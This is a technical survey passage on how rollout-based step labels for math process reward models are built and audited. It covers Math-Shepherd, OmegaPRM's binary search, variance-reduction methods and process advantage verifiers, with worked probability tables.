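
The accuracy of hard labels fell as the number of rollouts rose beyond four, which Math-Shepherd attributes to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human verdicts as rollouts increased, but a PRM trained on them was no better at choosing solutions than one trained on hard labels.

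### Why more rollouts can make hard labels worse

*Athena* (Shuai Wang, Zhenhua Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a repair that causes false positives. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer accepts the factors and ends with a fraction. A strong completer notices that the numbers being squared would not be whole, tries 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205.

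Suppose a completer makes such a repair in 5% of its rollouts. A step gets a positive hard label if at least one rollout succeeds, so the chance that the wrong step is labeled correct is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, with eight rollouts and 96% with sixty-four. If the completer also succeeds in 5% of its rollouts from a correct step, the false negative rate for that step falls from 66% to 4%. Both steps are equally likely to be labeled correct at any number of rollouts, so adding rollouts reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

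Whether accuracy rises or falls overall depends on the mix of steps. The last column below assumes that three-quarters of the steps are correct, with a success rate of 50%, and that the rest are wrong, with a repair rate of 5%. (These rates are illustrative.)

| Rollouts | Wrong step accepted (5% repaired) | Correct step rejected (5% success) | Correct step rejected (50% success) | Accuracy on the mix |
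|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 19% | 81% | 6% | 91% |
| 8 | 34% | 66% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 16 | 56% | 44% | under 0.1% | 86% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% | 76% |

The first few rollouts correct the labels of correct steps that had failed by chance. After that, hardly any correct steps are still mislabelled, and each extra rollout mainly makes wrong steps more likely to be labelled correct. Accuracy peaks at 92% with six rollouts and then falls towards 75%, the accuracy of labelling every step correct.

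With a stronger completer, label accuracy peaks at fewer rollouts. If 80% of its rollouts from correct steps and 20% of those from wrong steps reach the right answer, accuracy on the same mix is highest at two rollouts per step (88%) and falls to 79% at eight. This fits the early decline observed with the 70B completer.

Requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step correct made the PRM worse in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), even though the paper argues that a step with very few successes is often a wrong step that the completer happened to repair. The experiment used 3.17 million steps from problems with images, each labelled from 16 rollouts. The PRM's F1 on a human-annotated benchmark fell from 65.1 when one success was enough to 64.3 when at least two were required and 63.0 when at least three were. Training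 on soft labels gave 61.5. A second base model showed the same order.

Their explanation is that a stricter rule also rejects correct steps from which the solution is hard to finish. The results support this, since the single-success rule marked only 3.6% of the steps as wrong and still performed best. Li and colleagues did better by favouring training solutions that contained both accepted and rejected steps and whose accepted steps had reasonably high success rates. Training on a tenth of the data, selected this way, gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly above that of the full dataset.

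Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, adjust the threshold to the problem's difficulty instead. They score the completer's success after a step, divide that by its score when it starts from the problem alone, and accept the step if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose 0.5 after examining 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that humans had marked wrong still led to a right answer in at least one rollout.

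In the earlier sum of fractions, step A is correct but has a success rate of only 10%. Under the ratio, it would pass if the completer also solves the whole problem about 10% of the time. Step B, the wrong step that the completer repairs in 90% of rollouts, would pass too. Dividing by the starting success rate corrects for the difficulty of the problem but not for the completer's ability to repair wrong steps.

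### Larger completers and familiar questions

Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones as measured by cross-entropy loss, but only slightly more accurate. At four rollouts, labels from a 13B completer matched the annotators' on 85% of the 160 steps, compared with 86% for the 70B model, a difference of one or two steps.

The completer's training data made a clearer difference. Math-Shepherd fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B separately on GSM8K's training set, on that set without the questions whose steps were audited, and on MetaMATH. MetaMATH gave the best labels. Leaving out the audited questions gave a markedly larger loss than the other two datasets, and the paper concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance.

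That effect is surprisingly large, because 160 steps can come from at most 160 of GSM8K's about 7,500 training questions. Removing so few questions could hardly make a 70B model worse at arithmetic in general. The labels must have got worse because the model had not been trained on those particular questions.

Familiarity would help because a completer that has seen a worked solution will more often finish from a correct step, which makes false negatives rarer. It could also recover the remembered answer after a wrong step, which would add false positives, but on these questions the first effect evidently outweighed the second. In the extreme, a completer that remembers the answer would succeed from any step, so its labels, like those of the ideal solver who can always start again, would not show whether a step was correct.

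The audit is therefore too optimistic for a developer who wants to label new problems. Rollout labels need only an answer key, so in principle they extend to problems that have no written solution, but no completer has been trained on worked solutions to those problems. The 86% was measured on easy questions from the completer's training data, so it gives little idea of how accurate the labels would be on an unfamiliar olympiad problem.

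The PRM could still be useful on unfamiliar questions. Peiyi Wang and colleagues tried theirs on a Hungarian national school-leaving exam with 33 questions. Choosing among 256 solutions with the PRM earned 63 points, compared with 54 for an ORM and 46 for a single solution from the same generator. This is an encouraging sign that the PRM generalises, but 33 questions are too few to be conclusive, and the test graded the chosen solutions without checking any step labels.

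### Gains in reranking and reinforcement learning

Math-Shepherd became popular because it raised scores. To test reranking, Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem and compared their PRM with an ORM and majority voting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of their generators. The MATH figures come from a 500-problem subset of the test set.

| Generator and test | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
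|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM ranked first every time, although with DeepSeek-67B on MATH it beat the ORM by only eight or nine problems out of 500.

Math-Shepherd also used the PRM as a reward in proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, and gave the reward after each step instead of only at the end. Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM as the reward, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. LLaMA2-7B gained 6.6 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH. Reranking the improved Mistral model's solutions with a combination of the PRM and majority voting raised its accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH. On MATH, however, the PRM alone now did worse than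 majority voting.

All of these tests measure whether final answers are correct, so the gains are good evidence that the labels are useful but only weakly support the claim that the labels are correct.

### The comparison with human labels

On MATH, the team's PRM also chose better solutions than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Peiyi Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was about four times as large, and that the PRM800K annotators had judged solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The PRM trained on those human labels then had to rank solutions by LLaMA models fine-tuned on MetaMATH, which make different mistakes and write in a different style. The team doesn't claim that step labels from eight rollouts of a 7B model are better than those from trained annotators, which would be odd.

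This gap comes from the generator, while the off-policy mismatch in rollout labels comes from the completer. Rollout labels can have both problems, but human labels have only the first. An annotator's label for a GPT-4 step is right no matter which model continues from it, but a PRM trained on such steps may have had few training examples like the steps it later scores. Math-Shepherd reduced the generator gap by labelling solutions from models closer to those it would rank, but this meant accepting the completer's errors in its labels.

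The trade was sensible for a team with open models and no annotators, but the comparison is inconclusive as a test of label quality. Because PRM800K was at a disadvantage on these solutions, Math-Shepherd treats the effect of noise in its own labels as undetermined.

Later comparisons favour PRM800K's human labels. Sun and colleagues trained the same small model on each dataset and used it to rank 128 solutions per problem, written by models that had not contributed to either dataset. With Phi-3-mini, the PRM800K version reached 56.2% on MATH, while the Math-Shepherd version reached 48.8%, below the 51.6% from a plain majority vote. With Gemma2-2B the gap was much smaller, with 35.8% for PRM800K and 34.6% for Math-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a newer model on Math-Shepherd's data in a wider comparison of label types.

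The difference is larger when the task is to find a mistake. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) reports that on ProcessBench's MATH solutions that contain an error, the released 7B version of Math-Shepherd located the first wrong step 18.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The second PRM also started from a stronger mathematical model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the labels.

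### Label audits on harder problems

SPARE labels steps by having a language model compare them with a reference solution. To evaluate it, Rizvi and colleagues also implemented Math-Shepherd's procedure and checked both against human labels for 30 examples from GSM8K and 56 from MATH. The rollout labels were right for 87.3% of the GSM8K steps, close to the figure in the original audit, but for only 76.4% of the MATH steps. They repeated each annotation ten times, which reduces the sampling noise but not the uncertainty from testing so few problems.

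Most of the labeling errors seem to have been false negatives, or correct steps labeled wrong. Steps labeled correct were in fact correct more than 80% of the time, and more than 80% of the wrong steps were identified. Labels marking a step wrong were less reliable, as one would expect if the completing model struggled with the problems. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model used in these experiments solved 70% of GSM8K test problems but only 21% of those in MATH.

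Two other teams checked rollout labels against PRM800K, whose problems also come from MATH. Shuai Wang and colleagues used 50 of its problems and eight rollouts per step, and Xie and colleagues used part of its test set.

| Audit | Problems | Completer | Hard-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peiyi Wang and colleagues | GSM8K | LLaMA2-70B | 86% |
| Rizvi and colleagues | GSM8K | As in Math-Shepherd's procedure | 87.3% |
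| Rizvi and colleagues | MATH | As in Math-Shepherd's procedure | 76.4% |
| Shuai Wang and colleagues | PRM800K | Two 7B models | 78.2% and 80.1% |
| Shuai Wang and colleagues | PRM800K | Two models of 70B or more | 83.4% and 84.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | PRM800K | Seven Qwen models, 1.5B to 32B | 61.0% to 66.5% |

These accuracies are hard to compare because each depends on the share of correct steps in the sample. Shuai Wang and colleagues report that humans marked 12% of the steps in PRM800K as bad and another 12% as neutral. If their 50 problems had the same mix and neutral steps counted as correct, labeling every step correct would give 88% accuracy, higher than any of their single completers achieved.

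The audits also disagree about whether larger completers do better. They did for Shuai Wang and colleagues, as they had for the Math-Shepherd team. For Xie and colleagues, general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion scored 65.5%. A larger completer may help as long as the main problem is failure to finish solutions from valid steps. Once a completer can finish most of those solutions, more ability may increasingly lead it to repair wrong steps.

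*Athena* provides some evidence for this. It kept only the steps on which two completers gave the same label. If the two made errors independently, their individual accuracies imply that the shared labels would be right about 94% of the time for the two small models, 95% for a small model (Mistral-7B) with a large one (Qwen2.5-72B), and 97% for the two large ones. The actual figures were 82.3%, 94.1% and 85.6%. The two matched pairs fell about eleven points short of the prediction, while the mixed pair came close to it. So models of similar strength tend to make the same mistakes, presumably because weak ones get stuck after the same valid steps and strong ones repair the same wrong steps. Adding a second completer of similar strength, like adding rollouts, does little to remove these errors. A mixed pair does better, but it discards the steps on which the two disagree, which probably include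 many valid steps from which the solution is hard to finish.

The effect is extreme with reasoning models, which write long solutions and often recheck their own work. When Shuai Wang and colleagues used one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the strong completer, hard labeling marked more than 98% of steps as correct. If 12% of the steps in a dataset are wrong, as in PRM800K, labeling that marks fewer than 2% as wrong must miss at least five of every six errors.

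## Tree search and rollout budgets in OmegaPRM and later work

Math-Shepherd ran eight rollouts from every step of every solution, which is wasteful. If step 4 of a ten-step solution ruins it, the rollouts from steps 5 to 9 will mostly fail too and add little. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which searches only for the first wrong step and stores its rollouts for later use. Lightman and colleagues had already suggested that labels up to the first error are enough to train a PRM.

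### Halving a solution to find its first error

For an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer, OmegaPRM first runs eight rollouts from the prefix that ends at step 4. If at least one reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and searches steps 5 to 8. If none does, it searches steps 1 to 4. Three rounds isolate a single step and use 24 rollouts, instead of the 64 needed to check every step. In practice, OmegaPRM ignores line breaks and cuts a solution into about sixteen pieces of similar length, so it needs about four rounds.

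Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes no false positives or negatives. Under that assumption, every prefix before the first error has some successful rollouts and every later prefix has none. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, but rollouts from those prefixes can still succeed if the completer repairs the mistake.

Suppose the error is at step 3, and the completer repairs it in 20% of its rollouts from step 4. (The rates in these examples are illustrative.) The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83. If one does, the search moves on to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to the earlier steps. It labels steps 1 to 4 correct and marks a later step as the error, even though that step may follow logically from the mistake.

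The search can still go wrong in the other 17% of cases. It tests step 2, which is correct, and then step 3. If the repair rate there is also 20%, the search will probably find a success and mark step 4 as the first error. It identifies step 3 only if both batches fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. Testing every step in order would identify step 3 in about 17% of cases, because only one batch has to fail. Halving saves rollouts, but it creates more than one point where a single repair can lead to the wrong step.

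False negatives send the search in the opposite direction. If step 4 is correct but the completer reaches the correct answer from there only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.43. When they do, the search looks for an error in the first half and never tests the second.

The search reliably finds a place where successes stop. Because the completer sometimes solves the question from scratch and the full solution is wrong, each round keeps an earlier prefix with at least one success and a later one with none. The search ends when the two are adjacent. A solution may have several such places, and the search may land on any of them. The place it finds reflects value, because it marks where the completer stopped recovering in these samples.

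Solutions that correct themselves can make the search miss a mistake even without sampling error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that models often correct themselves in long solutions. Its annotation rules mark a step after an error as correct if the step fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as wrong if it builds on the mistake. If step 3 is wrong and step 4 fixes it, a perfect judge would mark step 4 correct, and the search would move past the error in step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* handles this by removing retracted content and judging only the derivation that remains.

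A stricter test at each midpoint would prevent many of the misses. *ReARTeR* (2025), a system for reasoning with retrieved documents, uses OmegaPRM's search but trains its PRM to accept a step only if more than half of the rollouts succeed. At the midpoint in the example, that rule would send the search too late in the solution only 1% of the time, but it would also reject most correct steps from which the completer usually fails.

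Wei Sun and colleagues apply their relative threshold from the last section during a binary search. With a threshold of 0.5, a 20% success rate at step 4 passes if the completer solves the whole problem less than 40% of the time. They also start the search earlier on hard problems and later on easy ones, because they found in 22,000 wrong solutions that errors come earlier when the problem is hard. If they located those errors with rollouts, part of the pattern may be an artefact, since a completer repairs more mistakes on easy problems, which makes the first error seem to come later.

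Their search also adjusts the number of rollouts, starting at 16 per problem and adding more until each completer has at least ten successes. Labelling took 64% less compute than testing steps in order. In the earlier comparison on Phi-3-mini's solutions, a PRM trained on the resulting 50,000 labels reached 57.2%, slightly above the one trained on PRM800K. This suggests that labels from a binary search can be useful.

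### The tree of stored prefixes

Every binary search produces rollouts with wrong answers, and OmegaPRM can search any of these next. It keeps them in a tree. The root is the question, each node is a prefix with the rollouts sampled from it, and each edge is one or more steps. In an illustration by Luo and colleagues, the soft label is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7. OmegaPRM adds nodes at steps 4 and 6 and records step 7 as wrong. Later searches can start from either new node.

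A prefix contributes rollouts to the pool of candidates only if some of them succeeded and some failed. To choose the next rollout τ from a prefix $c$, the algorithm takes the highest value of

$$\text{score}(c,\tau)=\alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(c)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(\tau)/L}+\kappa\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(c_i)}}{1+N(c)}$$

where MC is the soft label, len is the rollout's length in tokens, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited a prefix. The constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9, L = 500 and κ = 0.125.

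The first term favours short rollouts from prefixes that usually succeed. Luo and colleagues looked for wrong answers that the completer should have avoided because they expected a PRM to learn most from those. The second term favours prefixes with few visits.

Suppose two candidate rollouts are each 250 tokens long, and the search has made 16 visits in all. One comes from a prefix with a soft label of 7/8 and three visits, and scores 0.87 + 0.13 = 1.00. The other comes from a prefix with a soft label of 1/8 and no visits, and scores 0.52 + 0.50 = 1.02. The second term in each sum is the exploration bonus. The search selects the second rollout, which cuts its prefix's bonus by about half, so the search selects from the first prefix in the next round.

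### One and a half million labels

Luo and colleagues ran up to 100 searches on each of the 12,000 MATH training questions, with eight rollouts per tested prefix. With the same computing budget, they report 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step, a 75-fold gain. They trained on a random tenth of the 15 million. Binary search tests about four prefixes of a sixteen-piece solution instead of sixteen, which saves only a factor of four, so most of the gain must come from somewhere else. If the limit of 100 searches applied to this run, there were at most 1.2 million searches, and each produced at least 12 labels on average. That is more than the four or so prefixes a search tests, so the 15 million probably include many steps whose labels the algorithm inferred from the tests around them.

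Luo and colleagues tested the PRM by sampling 64 solutions per problem and taking a majority vote weighted by the PRM's scores. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a plain majority vote and with votes weighted by PRMs trained on three sets of labels. They made the labels in the "every step tested" column themselves, with the same Gemini model as completer.

| Generator and test | Plain majority vote | Every step tested | PRM800K | OmegaPRM |
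|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, MATH500 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

The abstract reports an improvement from 51% to 69.4% for Gemini Pro on MATH500, but plain voting accounts for all but 2.2 points (eleven problems) of that gain. OmegaPRM's labels still came first in all four rows. Their lead over the labels from testing every step could be due to OmegaPRM having many more labels.

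Luo and colleagues trained on soft labels, which limits the damage from a misdirected search. In the example above, when the faulty prefix at step 4 passes the midpoint test, its soft label averages 0.24, whereas a hard label would be 1. On a small set of labelled steps from MATH test problems, the PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for a version trained on pairs of steps.

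### Prefixes that never get a label

The search also decides which prefixes get labels at all, and this can skew the training data even if every label is right.

Before searching, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each question and dropped the questions that the completer always or never solved. They did this to reduce label errors, since false negatives are likely on very hard questions and false positives on very easy ones. But a question that the completer solves 2% of the time has a 52% chance of being dropped, so the filter leaves less data on the questions where the completer is weakest.

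Inside the tree, the search likewise never continues from a prefix if all eight rollouts from it fail. When the prefix is correct but hard to finish, the data lacks the reasoning that would have come next. The completer also writes every step in the tree, so the data contains no good or bad examples of methods it never uses. Math-Shepherd's training solutions came from two other generators, which could supply steps that its completer would not have written.

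The choice of prefixes can also bias the labels. A soft label is an unbiased estimate of value when a developer fixes the prefix in advance and keeps every result. OmegaPRM turns a tested prefix into a new node only if it comes before the located error, which requires at least one successful rollout. A prefix with a value of 0.05 has at least one success in 34% of batches, and in those batches the soft label averages 0.15, three times the true value.

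A binary search for errors also has to start from a wrong final answer, so the data has too few fully correct solutions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), which uses the method on problems with images, adds about 180,000 solutions with right answers, one for every three with wrong answers, and marks all their steps correct. The resulting dataset of 773,000 annotations is better balanced, but some of the added labels must be wrong. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, annotators found a wrong step in about half of the solutions with right answers.

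### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

Even for a well-chosen prefix, eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of value, with a standard error of 0.18 if the true value is 0.5. Zetian Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that this variance, rather than bias, is the main source of error in the labels.

They first prove that the soft label is already the best unbiased estimate from its own rollouts. Each rollout is like a coin toss that lands heads with probability $V$, the value of the prefix. The Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on unbiased estimators, implies that no unbiased estimate of $V$ from $K$ tosses can have a variance below $V(1-V)/K$. The soft label is the fraction of heads, which has exactly that variance, so improving on it requires extra information.

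The extra information comes from the next step, which has its own batch of rollouts. A prefix's value is the average of the values one step later, over all the next steps the completer might write. The next step's soft label is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the current prefix's value, provided that the completer wrote that step. Zetian Sun and colleagues average the two:

$$\hat V=\lambda\,\hat V_n+(1-\lambda)\,\hat V_{n+1}$$

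With $\sigma^2=V(1-V)$, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\lambda^2\,\frac{\sigma_n^2}{K}+(1-\lambda)^2\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{n+1}^2]}{K}+\mathrm{Var}[V_{n+1}]\Big)$$

There is no covariance term, because the two batches are independent once the next step is fixed, and the first batch has an expected average of $V_n$ whichever next step it is. The last term is the extra variance from using the next step, since some next steps are better than others.

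How much this helps depends on that spread. The table shows the best case for a prefix with a value of 0.5 and eight rollouts per batch.

| Standard deviation of next-step values | Best λ | Standard error | Equivalent number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.132 | 14.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.156 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.167 | 9 |

The second batch is as good as eight more rollouts from the prefix when the next step hardly affects the outcome, but only as good as one more when the next step determines it. Step A from the sum of fractions is an example of the latter, because the completer always succeeds after the key move and never otherwise. The method therefore helps least where a single step decides whether the solution succeeds. In their own simulation, Zetian Sun and colleagues found a gain equivalent to going from eight rollouts to about ten.

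The method also assumes that the next step comes from the model that writes the rollouts. This held in their experiments, where one fine-tuned model, LLemma-7B, wrote both the solutions and the rollouts. If a stronger generator had written the solution and split the fraction after step A, the next step's value would be 1. Averaging that equally with the completer's value of 0.1 for step A would give 0.55, which is too high. Inside OmegaPRM, the method would instead make the estimate too low, because the next step there comes from a rollout that has already failed.

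The spread of next-step values is not known in advance, so the PRM estimates it during training by predicting a histogram over the nine possible soft labels from eight rollouts. The algorithm tries several values of λ and uses one only if it lowers the predicted variance. This makes λ depend on the rollouts it weights, so the proof of unbiasedness does not strictly apply, because it treats λ as fixed.

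The gains are modest. With a PRM built on DeepSeek-Math-7B, best-of-32 accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%, and best-of-128 accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.6%. With one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best-of-32 accuracy stayed at 29.0% and best-of-128 accuracy rose from 31.6% to 31.8%. On GSM8K, best-of-128 accuracy rose by about one point with both PRMs. Beam search, which uses the PRM to choose among partial solutions, improved by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Fixing λ at 0.9 also gave 25.8% for best-of-32 on MATH-500 with the DeepSeek-based PRM, so the more elaborate method of choosing λ may contribute little.

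### Spending rollouts where the estimate is uncertain

Another way to reduce variance is to move rollouts from easy estimates to hard ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, which starts with six rollouts from a prefix and sorts them into three clusters by length and by the probability the model assigned to their text. It then computes a success rate and a margin of error for each cluster. While the margins are too wide, it samples more rollouts, in larger batches when the uncertainty is greater, and assigns each to the nearest cluster. It stops when the overall margin falls to 0.1, when every cluster's estimate is precise enough, or when the total reaches 32 rollouts.

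The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its share of the rollouts:

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{s_j}{n_j}=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{n}$$

Here cluster $j$ has $s_j$ successes in $n_j$ rollouts, and $n$ is the total number of rollouts. The cluster sizes cancel, leaving the ordinary soft label. The clusters affect only how many rollouts the method runs.

Prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, compared with 6.9 for those below 0.2 and 7.1 for those above 0.8. Ma and colleagues compare these averages with a fixed budget of 16, though Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both used eight. The averages fit the stopping rule if the margins are for about 68% confidence. At 95%, the paper's example, six failures in a row would leave a margin of about 0.19, so sampling would have to continue.

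This is a sensible way to estimate values to within a fixed margin, because the variance of a pass/fail outcome is largest when the success rate is 0.5. It is less suitable for finding correct steps from which the completer seldom reaches the right answer. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 53% chance that the first six rollouts all fail, and the method would then stop with a label of 0. With 32 rollouts, the chance that all fail is only 3%.

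Stopping early also biases the labels towards the extremes. Suppose sampling stops after six failures but continues to twelve rollouts if any of the first six succeeds. The labels for a prefix with a value of 0.10 would then average 0.07.

Ma and colleagues choose which path to extend using OmegaPRM's preference for short rollouts from successful prefixes, with a different bonus for less-visited prefixes. At iteration $t$, the bonus has weight $e^{-t/T}$ and the preference has weight $1 - e^{-t/T}$, so the search starts broad and later concentrates on prefixes where the completer does well. This would skew the data towards those prefixes even if the labels were precise.

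A PRM trained on the resulting dataset of about 200,000 examples scored an average of 23.4% across four benchmarks when choosing among four solutions by Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 20.9% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Half of that lead comes from AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, where the first PRM chose correct solutions to four problems and the PRM800K one to only one. The score on MATH500 is weak evidence because the paper also lists that benchmark as a source of its training problems. None of these comparisons keeps the problems and solutions the same while changing only how the rollouts are allocated.

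### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

Xie and colleagues found that labels stay far from human judgments however many rollouts are sampled, even though more rollouts reduce variance. This is compatible with the claim that variance is the main obstacle, because the two groups measure error against different targets. Xie and colleagues measure it against correctness, while Zetian Sun and colleagues measure it against the completer's value, for which the soft label is unbiased by construction, leaving only sampling error. Sun and colleagues deliberately set out to train a PRM that predicts value, and they treat models of step correctness as a separate category.

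Write $z$ for correctness, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared error of a soft label $y$ as an estimate of correctness is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-z)^2\big]=\frac{Q^{\mu}(1-Q^{\mu})}{K}+(Q^{\mu}-z)^2$$

More rollouts shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged. The table gives both terms for eight rollouts.

| Step | Value | Variance | Squared gap between value and correctness |
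|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nearly always finished | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Correct, finished half the time | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Step A (correct, rarely finished) | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.810 |
| Step B (wrong, usually repaired) | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.810 |

Variance is the larger term only if the completer succeeds more than eight times in nine from a correct step, or less than one time in nine from a wrong step. In both cases, the step's value already nearly agrees with its correctness.

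Variance matters more when a developer needs only a yes or no and sets a threshold. Suppose a step counts as correct when more than half of its rollouts succeed. A correct step with a value of 0.6 fails this test 41% of the time with eight rollouts and about 7% with 64, so the larger budget removes most of the error. But Step A fails almost every time with eight rollouts, and even more often with 64.

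The papers on variance contain real examples of the gap. Ma and colleagues list a step that proposes using the Euclidean algorithm to find the greatest common factor of 1001 and 2431. This is a standard, sound approach, but the step's estimated value is 0.18.

Zetian Sun and colleagues illustrate their set-up with a question in which a boy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and asks what number he should multiply 10 by. The first step of the solution says to multiply by the reciprocal, and has an estimated value of 0.317. The second says to multiply 10 by 3/2, which is the number he asked for, but the value falls to 0.179. The third multiplies and answers 15, and the value drops to 0. Presumably the completer usually goes on to multiply after the second step, as this solution does. A more precise estimate would only confirm the second step's low value.

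The difference between sampling error and completer bias matters more once a PRM trains on the labels. Sampling error makes some soft labels too high and others too low, so a PRM that sees many similar steps can average it out, and a larger dataset helps in much the same way as more rollouts per step. A completer that regularly fails after a certain kind of correct step makes all of those labels too low. More data of that kind would train the PRM to score those steps low more consistently.

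## Process advantage verifiers and the choice of completer

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject the premise, assumed so far, that any gap between a step's value and its correctness is an error in the label. They argue that the purpose of a step reward is to help a model get more final answers right, and that a model searching for an answer may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. They propose rewarding progress, which is the change a step makes in the chance of reaching the right answer, and measuring that chance with a different model from the one in training.

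They tried a new approach because, by their account, PRMs trained on automatic labels had beaten ORMs by only 1 to 2% in reinforcement learning.

### Progress instead of value

In reinforcement learning, the usual name for this kind of progress is advantage. The advantage of step $t$ under a completer μ is the value after the step minus the value before it:

$$A^{\mu}_t=Q^{\mu}(x,s_{1:t})-Q^{\mu}(x,s_{1:t-1})$$

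The value before the first step is μ's success rate from the problem alone. In the notebook problem from the first section, the completer reached the right answer in 7, 6, 2 and 0 of the eight rollouts from each of steps 1 to 4, respectively. Steps 2, 3 and 4 therefore have estimated advantages of −0.125, −0.5 and −0.25. The largest drop is at step 3, which contains the faulty expansion, whereas the hard label did not fall to 0 until step 4.

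Setlur and colleagues use beam search to argue for advantages. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps from each, and keeps the best of the results. In their example, it keeps two partial solutions and samples three steps from each.

| Next step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1b | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
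| 1c | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2a | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 2b | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2c | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A search that ranks by value abandons the second partial solution and keeps 1c and 1a, even though 1a made success less likely. Ranking by advantage instead keeps 2a and 1c.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks. If the model finished each surviving solution once, and the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 86.5% of the time with 1c and 1a, and 85% with 1c and 2a. How a prefix reached its current value doesn't affect its chance of success. The argument has to rest on exploration: 1a and 1c share all their earlier steps, so they may well fail together, and a search that keeps only those two has no other partial solution to continue. Setlur and colleagues accept that ranking by value does no harm on some problems, or when the search can keep any number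 of partial solutions.

### Why a policy gains nothing from its own advantages

Setlur and colleagues do not drop the final answer from the reward. They give each step an "effective reward" that combines the policy's own value with progress under another model, which they call the prover:

$$Q^{\pi}(x,s_{1:t})+\alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

Here π is the policy being trained, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight on progress. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict the second term.

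The obvious choice of prover is the policy itself, but this adds nothing. A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of each step in proportion to its reward. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prefix $c$, written $b(c)$, cancels out on average, because the probabilities of the possible next steps always sum to 1:

$$\sum_{s}\pi(s\mid c)\,\nabla\log\pi(s\mid c)\,b(c)=b(c)\,\nabla\sum_{s}\pi(s\mid c)=0$$

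The policy's value $Q^{\pi}$ and its advantage $A^{\pi}$ differ only by the value of the prefix, so $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\pi}$ has the same average effect as $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}$, which moves the policy in the same direction as outcome rewards alone. This result assumes exact advantages. In a real training run, per-step estimates could still reduce noise, because a reward based only on the final answer gives every step of a solution the same credit.

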